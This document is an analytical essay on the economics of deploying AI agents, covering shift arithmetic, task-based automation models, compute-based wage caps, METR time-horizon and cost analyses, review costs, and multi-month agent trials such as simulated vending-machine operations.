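A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so a post that someone must fill around the clock takes

168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 employees

or about 4.7 if each is away for six weeks a year. At a fully loaded labour cost of $50 an hour, such a post costs $8,400 a week. An agent that could fill it would seem to replace more than four people.

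The calculation is correct when the employer staffs every hour. For example, a support line might get 100 calls during the 40 office hours and 32 during the other 128 hours of the week. If each call lasts 15 minutes, that is 33 hours of conversation. An employer who staffs the line throughout pays for 168 hours, and staff spend 135 of them waiting for calls. An agent costs almost nothing while it waits, so it could save the wages of 4.2 full-time employees while computing for at most 20% of the week. Low demand outside office hours doesn't reduce this saving, but it means the agent has taken over 33 hours of work, not 168.

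Many employers leave the line closed at night. If one person answers it from nine to five, the agent replaces one job at most, and the night calls are a new service. Staffing the other 128 hours of the week would cost $6,400, or $200 for each of the 32 calls. An employer who doesn't do this presumably thinks an immediate answer is worth less than $200 a call, and it may be worth $2. Multiplying the value of the day job by 4.2 assumes that every night call is worth $200.

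For a backlog, the same arithmetic can give too low a figure. An agent that works faster than a person can do the work of far more than 4.2 employees, as long as the backlog doesn't run out and the reviewers can keep up.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Shift arithmetic also treats a post as one piece of work, but most jobs combine several tasks, and an agent may be able to do only some of them. Economists therefore usually analyse automation at the level of tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) argues that automation reduces demand for labour by moving tasks from people to machines (the displacement effect), while new tasks that people do better than machines increase it (the reinstatement effect), so the number of tasks an agent can do doesn't determine how many jobs disappear. The paper attributes the slow employment growth of the preceding three decades to faster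 displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

The tasks left to people become bottlenecks, which can determine the agent's duty cycle. If an analyst has to spend an hour with a client for each report, a 40-hour week allows 40 reports. An agent that prepares each report in half an hour is busy for 20 hours, or 12% of the 168-hour week. Doubling the agent's speed lowers the duty cycle to 6% and produces no more reports. More agent hours are useful only if the firm hires another analyst or shortens the meetings.

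In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so that one bad task spoils the whole. Michael Kremer introduced this kind of model in 1993, and *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* illustrates it with cooking, where getting most of a recipe right isn't enough. Five tasks done at 90% quality give an overall quality of 59%. If a machine takes over two of them, also at 90%, and the worker uses the freed time to raise the other three to 95%, overall quality rises to 69%. Each remaining human task also becomes more valuable, because its quality multiplies a better product. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income, and that indices which add up the automatable tasks in a job overstate displacement when the tasks depend on one another.

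The order of the tasks also affects how long an agent can run. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can run unattended only over consecutive steps, called a chain. If one step in a process of eleven is left to a person, the agent can run for ten steps in a row when the human step comes last, but only five at a time when it comes in the middle. A firm may therefore do best to give AI a step that a person does better, if leaving it to the person would break the chain. An agent that reaches a human step overnight has to wait until morning unless it can start on other items.

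### Partial and full automation

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, ask how much of a single task a firm should automate. In simplified notation, their model gives the cost of a task done partly by AI as

cost = [δ × (1 − r) + (1 − δ)] × W + κ

W is what the firm would pay people to do the whole task. δ is the share of the task that AI could do in principle, r is the share of human time that AI saves within that part, and κ is the cost of building and running the system. Raising r requires a more accurate AI, and κ rises steeply as accuracy approaches the level the task requires.

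Li and colleagues convert accuracy into saved time by measuring uncertainty. A biologist identifying an animal among 500 species starts with a lot of uncertainty, and an AI that narrows the list to five removes much of it. They set r equal to the share of the required reduction in uncertainty that the AI achieves, and assume that human time falls in proportion. Psychologists have found that people's reaction times increase steadily with uncertainty in simple choice tasks, but applying this to a biologist's working day is a large extrapolation.

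In a worked example of the cost model, a firm spends $100,000 a year on a task, 80% of which AI could do. A system that saves 90% of the human time in that part costs $20,000, and one that saves all of it costs $60,000. Including the remaining human work, the total is $48,000 with partial automation and $80,000 with full automation, so the firm should automate partially. If ten such firms share the cost of one system equally, each pays $2,000 or $6,000 for it. Each firm's total is then $30,000 with partial automation and $26,000 with full automation, so all ten should automate fully.

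Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 computer vision tasks in 263 occupations. They drew on a survey of 3,778 people familiar with the work and on 80 training set-ups that show how accuracy improves with data, computing and model size. When each firm builds its own system, only 10.8% of the pay for vision work is worth automating (8.4% partially and 2.4% fully). The total rises to 99.6% when the whole economy shares each system, with full automation accounting for 95.8%.

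Their abstract nevertheless calls partial automation "often the economically rational long-run outcome". Their own figures support this only for firms that build a system alone. A general-purpose agent rented by the token is closer to the shared case, because its provider spreads the development cost over all its customers. Each customer still pays for its own scaffold and checks, so it doesn't get the full benefit of sharing. The figures are also for vision systems, and how well they carry over to language models is uncertain.

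Even with economy-wide sharing, vision systems would take over work that accounts for less than 4% of US labour compensation. Airport security screeners are the most affected occupation, with 24% of their work time automated when each industry shares its systems. Gambling surveillance officers follow at 17%. A checkpoint staffed at every hour of the week takes 4.2 employees, and 24% of their time is about one job. The employer can cut that job only by regrouping the remaining work among fewer people. If someone must be at the checkpoint at every hour, the screeners have more spare time and the employer saves nothing.

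### How compute could cap wages

The break-even formula takes the wage as fixed, but agents that can do a job will also affect what it pays. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out where wages end up in an economy with AGI, which it defines as knowing how to do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, or compute.

Let α be the compute needed to replicate an hour of some kind of human work, and let A be the value of what one more unit of compute produces elsewhere in the economy. An employer can get the hour's work from a machine for α × A, and so has no reason to pay a person more:

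wage per hour ≤ α × A

Workers who can do several kinds of work earn most from the one that takes the most compute to replicate, so the highest α among their tasks caps their wage. If replicating an hour of an accountant's most compute-intensive task takes $8 worth of compute, the accountant's wage ends up at $8 an hour or less, but the cap would be $300 if it took $300 worth. Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because workers as a group could always produce as they did without it. Labour's share of income still tends to zero, since compute keeps growing while the value of human work doesn't.

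The result depends on several assumptions. AGI must cover physical and social work as well as office work. Compute must grow without limit. Production must have constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both labour and compute doubles output. Competitive markets must pay workers and the owners of compute exactly what each adds to output.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, dispute most of these. Scarce materials such as rare earths could limit growth however much compute there is, and the owners of AI might gain enough political power that workers are no longer paid the value they add. They also doubt that compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes, because improvements in chips have slowed and many tasks still cost far more with AI than with people. One of their examples is out of date. The best AI score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 was 16% when they wrote,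 but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), quotes an ARC Prize figure of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Another example is an estimate that people would remain cheaper for many vision tasks for decades, even if automation costs halved every year. Li and colleagues, including Thompson, studied the same set of tasks and found nearly all of that work worth automating once firms share systems, so the estimate depends heavily on who builds the AI.

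Physical work is a longer-lasting obstacle. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies the observation that seeing, moving and handling objects are easy for people but often take enormous amounts of compute. If no amount of compute can automate some essential physical tasks, or compute stops growing, people keep doing them and labour keeps a positive share of income. This result depends on allowing α, the compute needed to automate a task, to be infinite, or on compute being bounded. The note presents it as relaxing an assumption that α is the same for every task, but Restrepo already lets α vary.

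The wage cap complicates Shipper's test in two ways. If competition from agents brings a $100 wage down to $8, an agent that costs $8 an hour no longer saves the employer anything. AGI also wouldn't make it worthwhile to run agents in every job. Restrepo expects people to keep some "supplementary" work, which doesn't have to expand for the economy to grow, possibly including hospitality and crafts. Machines could do this work, but their compute would be worth more elsewhere.

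### Turning repeated work into a program

Repetitive work may not need an agent that never stops, even when there is plenty of it. If the steps are always the same, the model can work them out once and write them down as an ordinary program, which then does the work without the model. This is called compilation, by analogy with the software that translates code for a computer to run.

*Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) compares the costs of collecting five pieces of information from each of 500 web profiles. An agent that rereads the page at each of five steps processes 50 million tokens, for about $150. Storing and reusing 90% of that text lowers the cost to about $15. In Chundru's system, the model reads a simplified page once and writes a list of instructions, which a simple program follows for all 500 profiles. This costs less than $0.10 in inference.

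Chundru, who works at the automation vendor Selfotix, calculated the $150 and $15 figures rather than measuring them on a continuously running agent. In a practical test, the compiled approach produced usable instructions in 101 of 110 attempts, with success rates from 80% for filling in forms to 94% for identifying the software behind a website. The usable instructions then gave correct results 95% to 98% of the time.

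The comparison also omits the cost of having a person check the instructions before they run. Six minutes of checking at $100 an hour adds $10. A continuous agent costs 30 cents per profile by Chundru's figures, or three cents with stored text. If nobody checks the continuous agent, compiling pays for itself after 34 profiles at the higher price and 337 at the lower. If the website changes before then and someone has to check new instructions, the continuous agent is cheaper. Chundru expects such changes to be rare on ordinary business websites, but accepts that continuous agents are better for interfaces that change often or that software can only read as images.

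Long repetition is also hard for agents, unlike for an ordinary program, whose loop runs to the last item however many there are. In *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive office work, agents that could handle each item correctly on its own still failed to complete the whole series. The cheapest agent with useful results cost about $5 to $10 per task.

This suggests that an owner who minimises costs will compile repetitive work into programs, and that the work that keeps a reasoning agent busy must be varied. If so, continuous computing would be better evidence of general capability than the invoice agent example implies. This inference depends on whether compiled programs do the work as well as the model.

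Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, tested this with three jobs of 2.6 to 5.6 million items each: extracting details from product listings, judging whether products match a shopper's search, and detecting text written by AI. Each agent had ten hours, one graphics processor and a budget of five million tokens, far too few for the model to read every item itself. The agent could write a program, train a small model or combine the two. The table below shows what Anthropic's Opus 5, the best of the ten models tested, achieved on 2.6 million pairs of searches and products. It also includes Jev, a model built to do repetitive work cheaply. Quality is measured by macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives equal weight to each category of answer.

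| Method | Quality (macro-F1) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 judges each pair | 0.609 | $17,273 (estimated) |
| Jev judges each pair | 0.531 | $105 (estimated) |
| Opus 5 builds a cheaper substitute | 0.499 | $26 |

The substitute keeps 82% of the quality at about 1/657 of the cost. Most attempts did much worse relative to their own model. In 48 of 60 runs, the result scored below the range that the same model plausibly achieves when it handles items one by one. In 31, it did worse than a fixed script that spent the same number of tokens training a small model. A model that does a task well may still build a poor substitute for itself. GPT 5.6 Terra and Sonnet 5 both scored about 0.44 at extracting product details directly, but their substitutes scored 0.405 and 0.154.

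So the inference holds only where the loss of quality costs less than the cheaper software saves. Having Opus 5 judge every pair costs an extra two-thirds of a cent per pair. A shop that loses more than that from worse search results should pay for it, and should keep the model reading listings for as long as new ones arrive. That agent would generate tokens continuously for a cost-conscious owner while answering the same question over and over. Work that can't yet be compiled into cheaper software without losing quality may be varied, but it may also be a single narrow judgment.

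An owner can test whether a job needs an agent by having one build a substitute and comparing the two on a sample of 1,000 items. If the substitute does equally well, the owner should use it and turn the agent off. A more capable agent may therefore run for fewer hours than a weaker one on the same backlog, because it can build a substitute good enough to finish the job.

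## Benchmark measurements of agent cost against human cost

The break-even formula uses an agent's time horizon and the hourly costs of running it and checking its work. Benchmarks give fairly good estimates of the horizon, at least for software, but their estimates of the running cost are disputed. Few benchmarks measure the cost of checking, which matters most once inference is cheap.

### How METR measures time horizons

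METR starts with a set of tasks, most of them in software. The set in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228, up from 170 in the original version. The shortest take people a few seconds, and 31 take eight hours or more.

METR measures the length of each task by asking people with relevant expertise to do it and averaging the times of those who succeed. When it has no such times, it estimates the length, as it did for 26 of the 31 longest tasks.

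Each model then attempts the tasks inside a scaffold. METR wants to know the best a model can do at any price, so it lets the model keep spending tokens until more spending no longer helps. It then fits a curve to the successes and failures:

probability of success on a task of length t = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/T)^b)

T is again the time horizon, and the exponent b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A b of 0.86 makes the 80% horizon one-fifth of the 50% horizon, in line with METR's original data. With that b, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds on 94% of one-hour tasks, 74% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of tasks that take a person 135 hours.

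METR repeats the fit on random resamples of its tasks and runs to see how much the horizon varies. It then plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time.

A long horizon is not evidence that an agent can run for a long time, since the agent might finish 27 hours of human work in one hour.

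### The November 2026 figures

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth per year. The best public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers METR can check. The researchers report that models are also improving at work that is harder to score.

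The doubling time depends on the period measured and the tasks used. The table shows the doubling times METR found in January 2026 with its original and enlarged task sets.

| Models released | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The enlarged task set has no results for models from before 2023, so METR used the old results in the first row. With the new tasks, progress since 2023 looks about 20% faster, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. November's doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is much shorter than the long-run trend but no shorter than METR's earlier figures for models since 2024.

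The horizon of any single model is much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the benchmark had few tasks left that were hard enough to distinguish the model from a stronger one.

If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from those 12 hours, it would have reached about 68 hours after nine months. Starting from the bottom of the interval, it would have reached 30 hours. The 27 hours that METR measured in November come from harder tasks, so they don't imply that progress slowed. But an owner who puts 68 hours into the break-even formula instead of 27 gets a limit 2.5 times as long.

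### How reliable the horizons are

METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exact, although it often comes from a few people or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added this uncertainty to the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves changed much more. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

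The doubling time is more robust because it depends only on ratios. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. The break-even length is proportional to T, so any error in T changes it by the same factor. In the worked example with a $20 review, an error of up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction means the 57-hour limit could be anywhere from 25 to 131 hours.

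Averaging only the successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose three people try a task. One finishes in four hours, and the other two give up after eight hours each. METR records four hours, but an employer who hired all three would have paid for 20. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

An error that grows with task length would also change the doubling time. Such an error could arise if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test without more data. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-hour tasks, but tasks recorded at 27 hours would take a typical expert twice as long. Growth measured as one hour to 27 hours would actually be one hour to 54, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would actually be about 3.0 months.

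A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models. They found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere, so a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. In METR's data, GPT-4's horizon was about three and a half minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour, so much of the growth between them was in the range where difficulty barely rises. Growth since then has been in the range where difficulty rises almost steadily.

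A more serious problem is that benchmark horizons may not apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam converted the benchmark-based horizons from a general capability index, so conversion errors may account for part of the gap. If the full factor of 33 applied to an owner's work, the 57-hour limit would fall to 1.7 hours, and agents would still be worth using for short tasks but not for week-long projects.

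### Ord's reading of the cost curves

A longer time horizon has little economic value if the agent costs more than a person. METR looks for the best performance at any price, so the growth in time horizons it reports could in principle come from spending ever more on tokens. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) compares this possibility to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible rather than what is practical.

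Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at the agent's 50% horizon divided by the length of that horizon. He estimates it from METR's chart of the horizon each model reaches as its budget per task increases. Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. METR's total spending was unsuitable for the estimate because METR often keeps spending long after a model has stopped improving.

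The sweet spot is the point where a model's curve touches the lowest of these lines, which is where its hourly cost is lowest. Up to this point, 10% more spending extends the horizon by more than 10%, and beyond it by less. The saturation point is where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so 10% more spending extends the horizon by only 1%. Ord acknowledges that the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

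At the sweet spot, hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. The agents' hourly costs were much higher on longer tasks. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve began to flatten. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. By this reading, one attempt by o3 at a 1.5-hour task costs $525 and fails half the time, so each success costs $1,050 on average, while the engineer would cost $180.

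Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that practical uses will fall further behind METR's trend over time. He also cautions that the chart covers few models and that some curves jump at the end because the model waited until the last moment to answer. He adds that METR estimated the OpenAI models' prices from those of o1, an expensive predecessor, so their true costs could be several times lower.

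### The cost of individual runs

A later reanalysis of METR's records of individual runs, posted on the forum LessWrong, reaches the opposite conclusion. It measures the cost ratio, which is the inference cost of a task divided by the cost of paying a human to do it. For each model, it reports the median ratio across successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's horizon.

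The median is about 3% for the leading models in the data. It does not trend upward across successive models, even though horizons grew from minutes to hours. For an engineer who costs $100 an hour, 3% is $3, the inference cost used in the worked example for the break-even length.

The reanalysis also asks how fast horizons grow when an owner refuses to spend more than a fixed share of the human cost. It defines an affordable horizon as the longest task on which a model has at least a 50% chance of both succeeding and staying within the cap:

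chance of an affordable success = chance of success × chance that a success is affordable

If a model succeeds on 70% of four-hour tasks and 80% of those successes stay within the cost cap, it has a 56% chance of completing a four-hour task affordably. This is above the 50% threshold, so its affordable horizon is longer than four hours. If only 60% of the successes stay within the cap, the chance falls to 42% and the horizon is shorter than four hours.

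The affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was uncapped or capped at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the human cost. The difference is modest, since a horizon grows 16-fold in a year at the faster rate and about 12-fold at the slower one. At the hourly rate of Ord's engineer, the tightest cap allows $3.75 for each hour of human work. If higher spending had driven the progress, a cap that low should have slowed it far more.

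### Why the two methods disagree

In METR's chart, each budget is a cap, and any run that would have cost more counts as a failure. The horizon at a given budget comes from a curve fitted to all tasks, so successes on long tasks raise it too. Reaching a given horizon therefore requires a budget large enough for tasks well beyond it. Ord's method divides this large budget by the shorter horizon.

Suppose an agent costs $1 per hour of human work on every task. Its horizon reaches 1.6 hours only when the budget is large enough for some four-hour tasks, which cost $4. Dividing $4 by 1.6 hours gives $2.50 an hour, even though every task costs $1 an hour.

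For GPT-5, the median successful run on a task of one to two hours cost $1.29. On the chart, the model needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. Across models, the implied hourly cost was 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful runs near the horizon. The mismatch in lengths explains a factor of 2.5 in the example above. Much of the rest presumably comes from using a cap at all, because a cap has to cover the most expensive runs, while the owner pays only for what each run uses. Since the overstatement varies so much between models, the upward trend Ord found may be an artefact too.

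The reanalysis could understate costs because its main result counts only successes, and a model may succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for their length. Its cost ratios stay below 1 at the 80% horizon, where most attempts succeed. Including failed runs changes the figures little for most models, but raises them for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are also expensive. The costs are also estimates, because METR's data give only the total number of tokens for most runs. The reanalysis multiplies this total by the plain average of each model's input and output token prices, and has checked the result against exact costs for only a few tasks.

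On balance, the reanalysis better measures what matters to an owner, which is the cost of having an agent do a task of a given length. Ord's warning still applies to anyone who pays for the last bit of performance from a model, where each improvement costs far more than the previous one.

Neither analysis includes the cost of review. At the horizon, half of all attempts fail, so a cost ratio of 3% per attempt becomes about 6% per success if failures cost as much as successes. A $20 review per hour of work adds another 40%, for a total of 46%. At least for work that software can't check, the omitted review cost is much larger than the cost the two sides disagree about.

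Both analyses also use models that others have since surpassed. The newest in Ord's main chart is GPT-5, and the reanalysis dates from the time of GPT-5.4. More recent cost figures come from benchmarks that are too narrow to show whether the cost ratio has stayed near 3%, but they include more of the total cost.

### The cost of a usable result

*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents spend to produce something a customer would accept. Each agent has 45 minutes to write a training task for another AI model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and is given an existing task and a record of the model's attempts at it.

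A usable task must have no disqualifying defect, such as an answer that the solver can find without doing the work, and it must differ from the old task in more than names. It must also be of the right difficulty, meaning that the target model solves it in one to four of six attempts, since the model learns little from a task that it always or never solves.

Each of five agents made 48 attempts. Between 75% and 85% of their tasks were too easy or too hard. The table shows the token cost per usable task at September 2026 prices. The last column adds the cost of an illustrative human check, which takes 15 minutes at $100 an hour for each task of the right difficulty.

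| Agent | Usable tasks out of 48 | Token cost per usable task | With human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | $4.81 | $65 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 7 | $10.49 | $35 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | $11.88 | $40 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | $18.69 | $46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | $27.69 | $53 |

One attempt by DeepSeek cost only 50 cents, but each usable result took nearly ten attempts. DeepSeek also produced 12 tasks of the right difficulty, more than any other agent, but seven of them had a disqualifying defect. Someone has to read a task to find such a defect, so DeepSeek, which had the lowest token cost, becomes the most expensive agent once human review is included.

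Luo and colleagues did not measure how long a human expert takes, so these figures show a break-even point but not a cost ratio. With the check included, an expert who charges $100 an hour would have to write an acceptable task in about 21 minutes to match the cost of the cheapest agent, Qwen 3.8 Max. The token costs leave out the target model's six attempts, its trial runs while the agent was working, and the AI judge that looked for defects.

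In the same study, Kimi K3's usable tasks rose from nine to 29 out of 48 when it had 180 minutes per task instead of 45. It used the extra time mainly to adjust the difficulty. The cost per usable task rose from $11.88 to $12.62, while the running time per usable task fell from 244 minutes to 230. The owner could have got the same output at about the same cost by running more short sessions. One copy running continuously for a week would produce about 25 to 50 usable tasks, depending on the agent.

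### The labour of checking

Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026), in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, measured the other costs of work that combines an agent with simulation software. They ran agents on their own small computers and compared them with a model in the cloud. The tasks included repairing faulty models of power converters, building new ones from a specification, and studying faults in electricity networks. After each run, a separate program simulated the result under conditions the agent had not seen.

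They calculate the cost of a solved task from p, the share of runs that succeed:

cost per solved task = cost of a successful run + ((1 − p) ÷ p) × cost of a failed run

Failed and successful runs had different costs under most conditions, whereas the break-even formula uses the same cost for both. The average failed run cost between 0.94 and 2.9 times as much as a successful one. Agents that had not found a solution often continued until they reached their token limit.

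The energy and time used per solved task depended far more on the success rate than on the amount used per run. When repairing faulty models, gpt-oss-120b used about 15 kilojoules of energy per run and the larger Flash-Next used about 70. But gpt-oss-120b solved only 8 of 111 tasks, so it used 215 kilojoules per solved task, while Flash-Next solved 73% and used 96. A lower output limit could also increase the running time per solved task. With a limit of 115,000 output tokens, Flash-Next built a working converter in only one of 48 runs, and it often failed because it reached the limit before writing anything. With twice the limit, it succeeded in 32 of 62 runs, and the running time per solved task fell from about 70 hours to 5.2 hours, compared with 23 minutes for the cloud model.

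Better information helped even more on one tuning task, where Flash-Next succeeded in 3 of 160 runs when it had to submit its settings blind and in 15 of 16 when it could see a simulation of each proposal.

Electricity cost almost nothing. Even the converter that took 70 hours used only 2.3 kilowatt-hours, or about 35 cents at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, although this excludes the rest of the computer. The study also includes a measured example of the restart rule. A computer that keeps a model loaded draws about 37% of its working power while idle, but reloading the model also takes energy, so keeping it loaded saves energy only if the next job arrives within about 18 minutes.

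The engineers said labour was the largest cost but did not give a figure. Before they could compare results, they had to write and test a checking program for each kind of task, set the criteria, and prevent agents from reading one another's answers.

Most of this checking cost is fixed for each kind of task, and the hourly review cost r in the break-even formula doesn't include it. A checking program that takes 40 hours to write at $100 an hour costs $4,000, which is $4 per task over 1,000 similar tasks but $400 per task over ten. An owner can therefore keep an agent busy much more cheaply with similar work than with varied work. This favours continuous deployment on similar tasks, which is the weakest evidence of general capability.

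Some checking takes little time, however. On the network studies, the local agent failed four of its 13 first attempts, and in three of those failures an engineer would have noticed the problem by reading the agent's own report.

Research results are harder to check than circuit designs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examines 24 systems that automate parts of scientific work. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds or records that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run. To check the results of such a system, a buyer would have to redo much of the work, and token prices don't include that cost.

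The engineers' token records are also relevant to the price estimates in the LessWrong reanalysis. Over a month of runs, 99% of all tokens were input tokens, and the model had already processed 94.9% of those. Providers usually charge less for input than for output, and even less for cached input. If METR's token totals have a similar mix, averaging the input and output prices overstates the cost, and the true cost ratio is below 3%.

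### Results per hour of human work

Many people work alongside agents instead of handing tasks over completely, so the useful measure for them is how much they achieve per hour of their own time. METR's first trial of this kind found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in early 2025. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why that trial's results were unreliable.

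The trial required developers to do some of their work without AI, and more and more of them refused to take part. Those who expect to gain the most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would understate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. Developers who ran several agents at once could not reliably say how long they had spent on each task.

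In November 2026, METR tried a design that avoids the first problem by having everyone use AI and randomly assigning the model. In the pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up a program that trains a language model. They worked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5.

People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the group with the older model achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. At $100 an hour, this saved $360 of labour, so Fable 5 would be the better choice on this task even if its tokens cost $300 more in total. Comparing prices per token would not show this saving. The limit applies only to the person's time, so the design could also measure what an agent adds by working while the person is away.

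This was a pilot with a single task, and a program's running time is unusually easy to measure. Nobody in it worked without AI, so it can't provide a cost ratio against human labour alone. The refusals in the earlier trial suggest that people willing to work without AI are becoming harder to find.

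## Trials of agents on work lasting days to months

Because a benchmark task ends when the agent submits its answer, several groups have instead given agents a whole operation to run, either simulated or real. An agent running a shop, for example, has to pay rent every month, and a bad order in March can still cost it money in June.

Such trials can test profit (whether the operation earns more than it costs), persistence (whether the agent keeps it running properly for weeks or months) and breadth (whether the agent can handle many kinds of work). An agent can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

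### Twenty simulated vending machines

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts one agent in charge of 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. The machines are in factories, offices, shopping areas and housing, and on campuses, and they share one warehouse. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and a catalogue of 1,372 products. Each day it can study sales, change prices, order stock and send staff to refill machines. Orders take about three days to arrive, each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan, and products expire after 30 or 90 days. The score is the agent's final cash plus the purchase price of its unexpired stock.

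The simulated customers are based on six months of sales records from 99 real machines. Shi and colleagues checked the simulation against eight weeks of held-back sales, and its total volume was within 0.7% of the real total. They had to assume the profit margins and how customers react to prices, so the simulated sales volumes are more realistic than the amounts of money.

The trial compared five models with a rule-based program that uses standard inventory formulas. The program predicts each product's sales from the past 30 days, balances the risk of running out against the risk of spoilage, and refills the machines weekly. Each model made three runs in the same simulated world. The last column below is approximate because it is calculated by dividing a model's average growth by its growth per dollar.

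| Operator | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation | Growth per dollar of inference (yuan) | Inference cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 | 1,117 | $241 |
| Rule-based program | 211 | n/a | n/a | none |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 | 7,023 | $15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 | 31,010 | $3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 | 3,235 | $19 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 | 1,920 | $27 |

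All 15 runs made money. All three GPT-6.1 Sol runs beat the rule-based program and the other 12 runs fell short of it, so a few unlucky runs don't explain the other models' weak averages. Kimi K3's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 46% of its average, compared with about 11% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The rule-based program's results varied by about 1% across three different simulated worlds.

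GPT-6.1 Sol spent about 80 times as much on inference as DeepSeek for about 2.9 times the growth in assets. An owner with one network of machines should compare the extra spending with the extra growth. An additional $238 of inference brought in an additional 175,000 yuan, or about $25,000 at seven yuan to the dollar. Growth per dollar matters only to an owner who can't afford inference for all their networks. The rule-based program is a more serious competitor, because it beat all four cheaper models and uses no inference.

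The trial also shows that such an operation needs little computing. GPT-6.1 Sol made 3,950 tool calls in 180 days, or about 22 a day. Even if each call took a minute, its duty cycle in a real network would be 1.5%.

AutoVend tests profit and persistence, but not breadth, because the agent's 18 tools are built for one trade. The results on persistence are discouraging. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly between days 136 and 165 than between days 16 and 45. Conditions also changed over that time, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the agents' decisions got worse, but the results show little sign that months of experience improved them.

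### A simulated year with one machine

The AI safety company Andon Labs runs an older test of the same kind, *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and operates one vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers and negotiate with them by email, and its score is the money in the bank at the end. According to Epoch AI's page on the test, Andon Labs added difficulties after its experience with real machines, including dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

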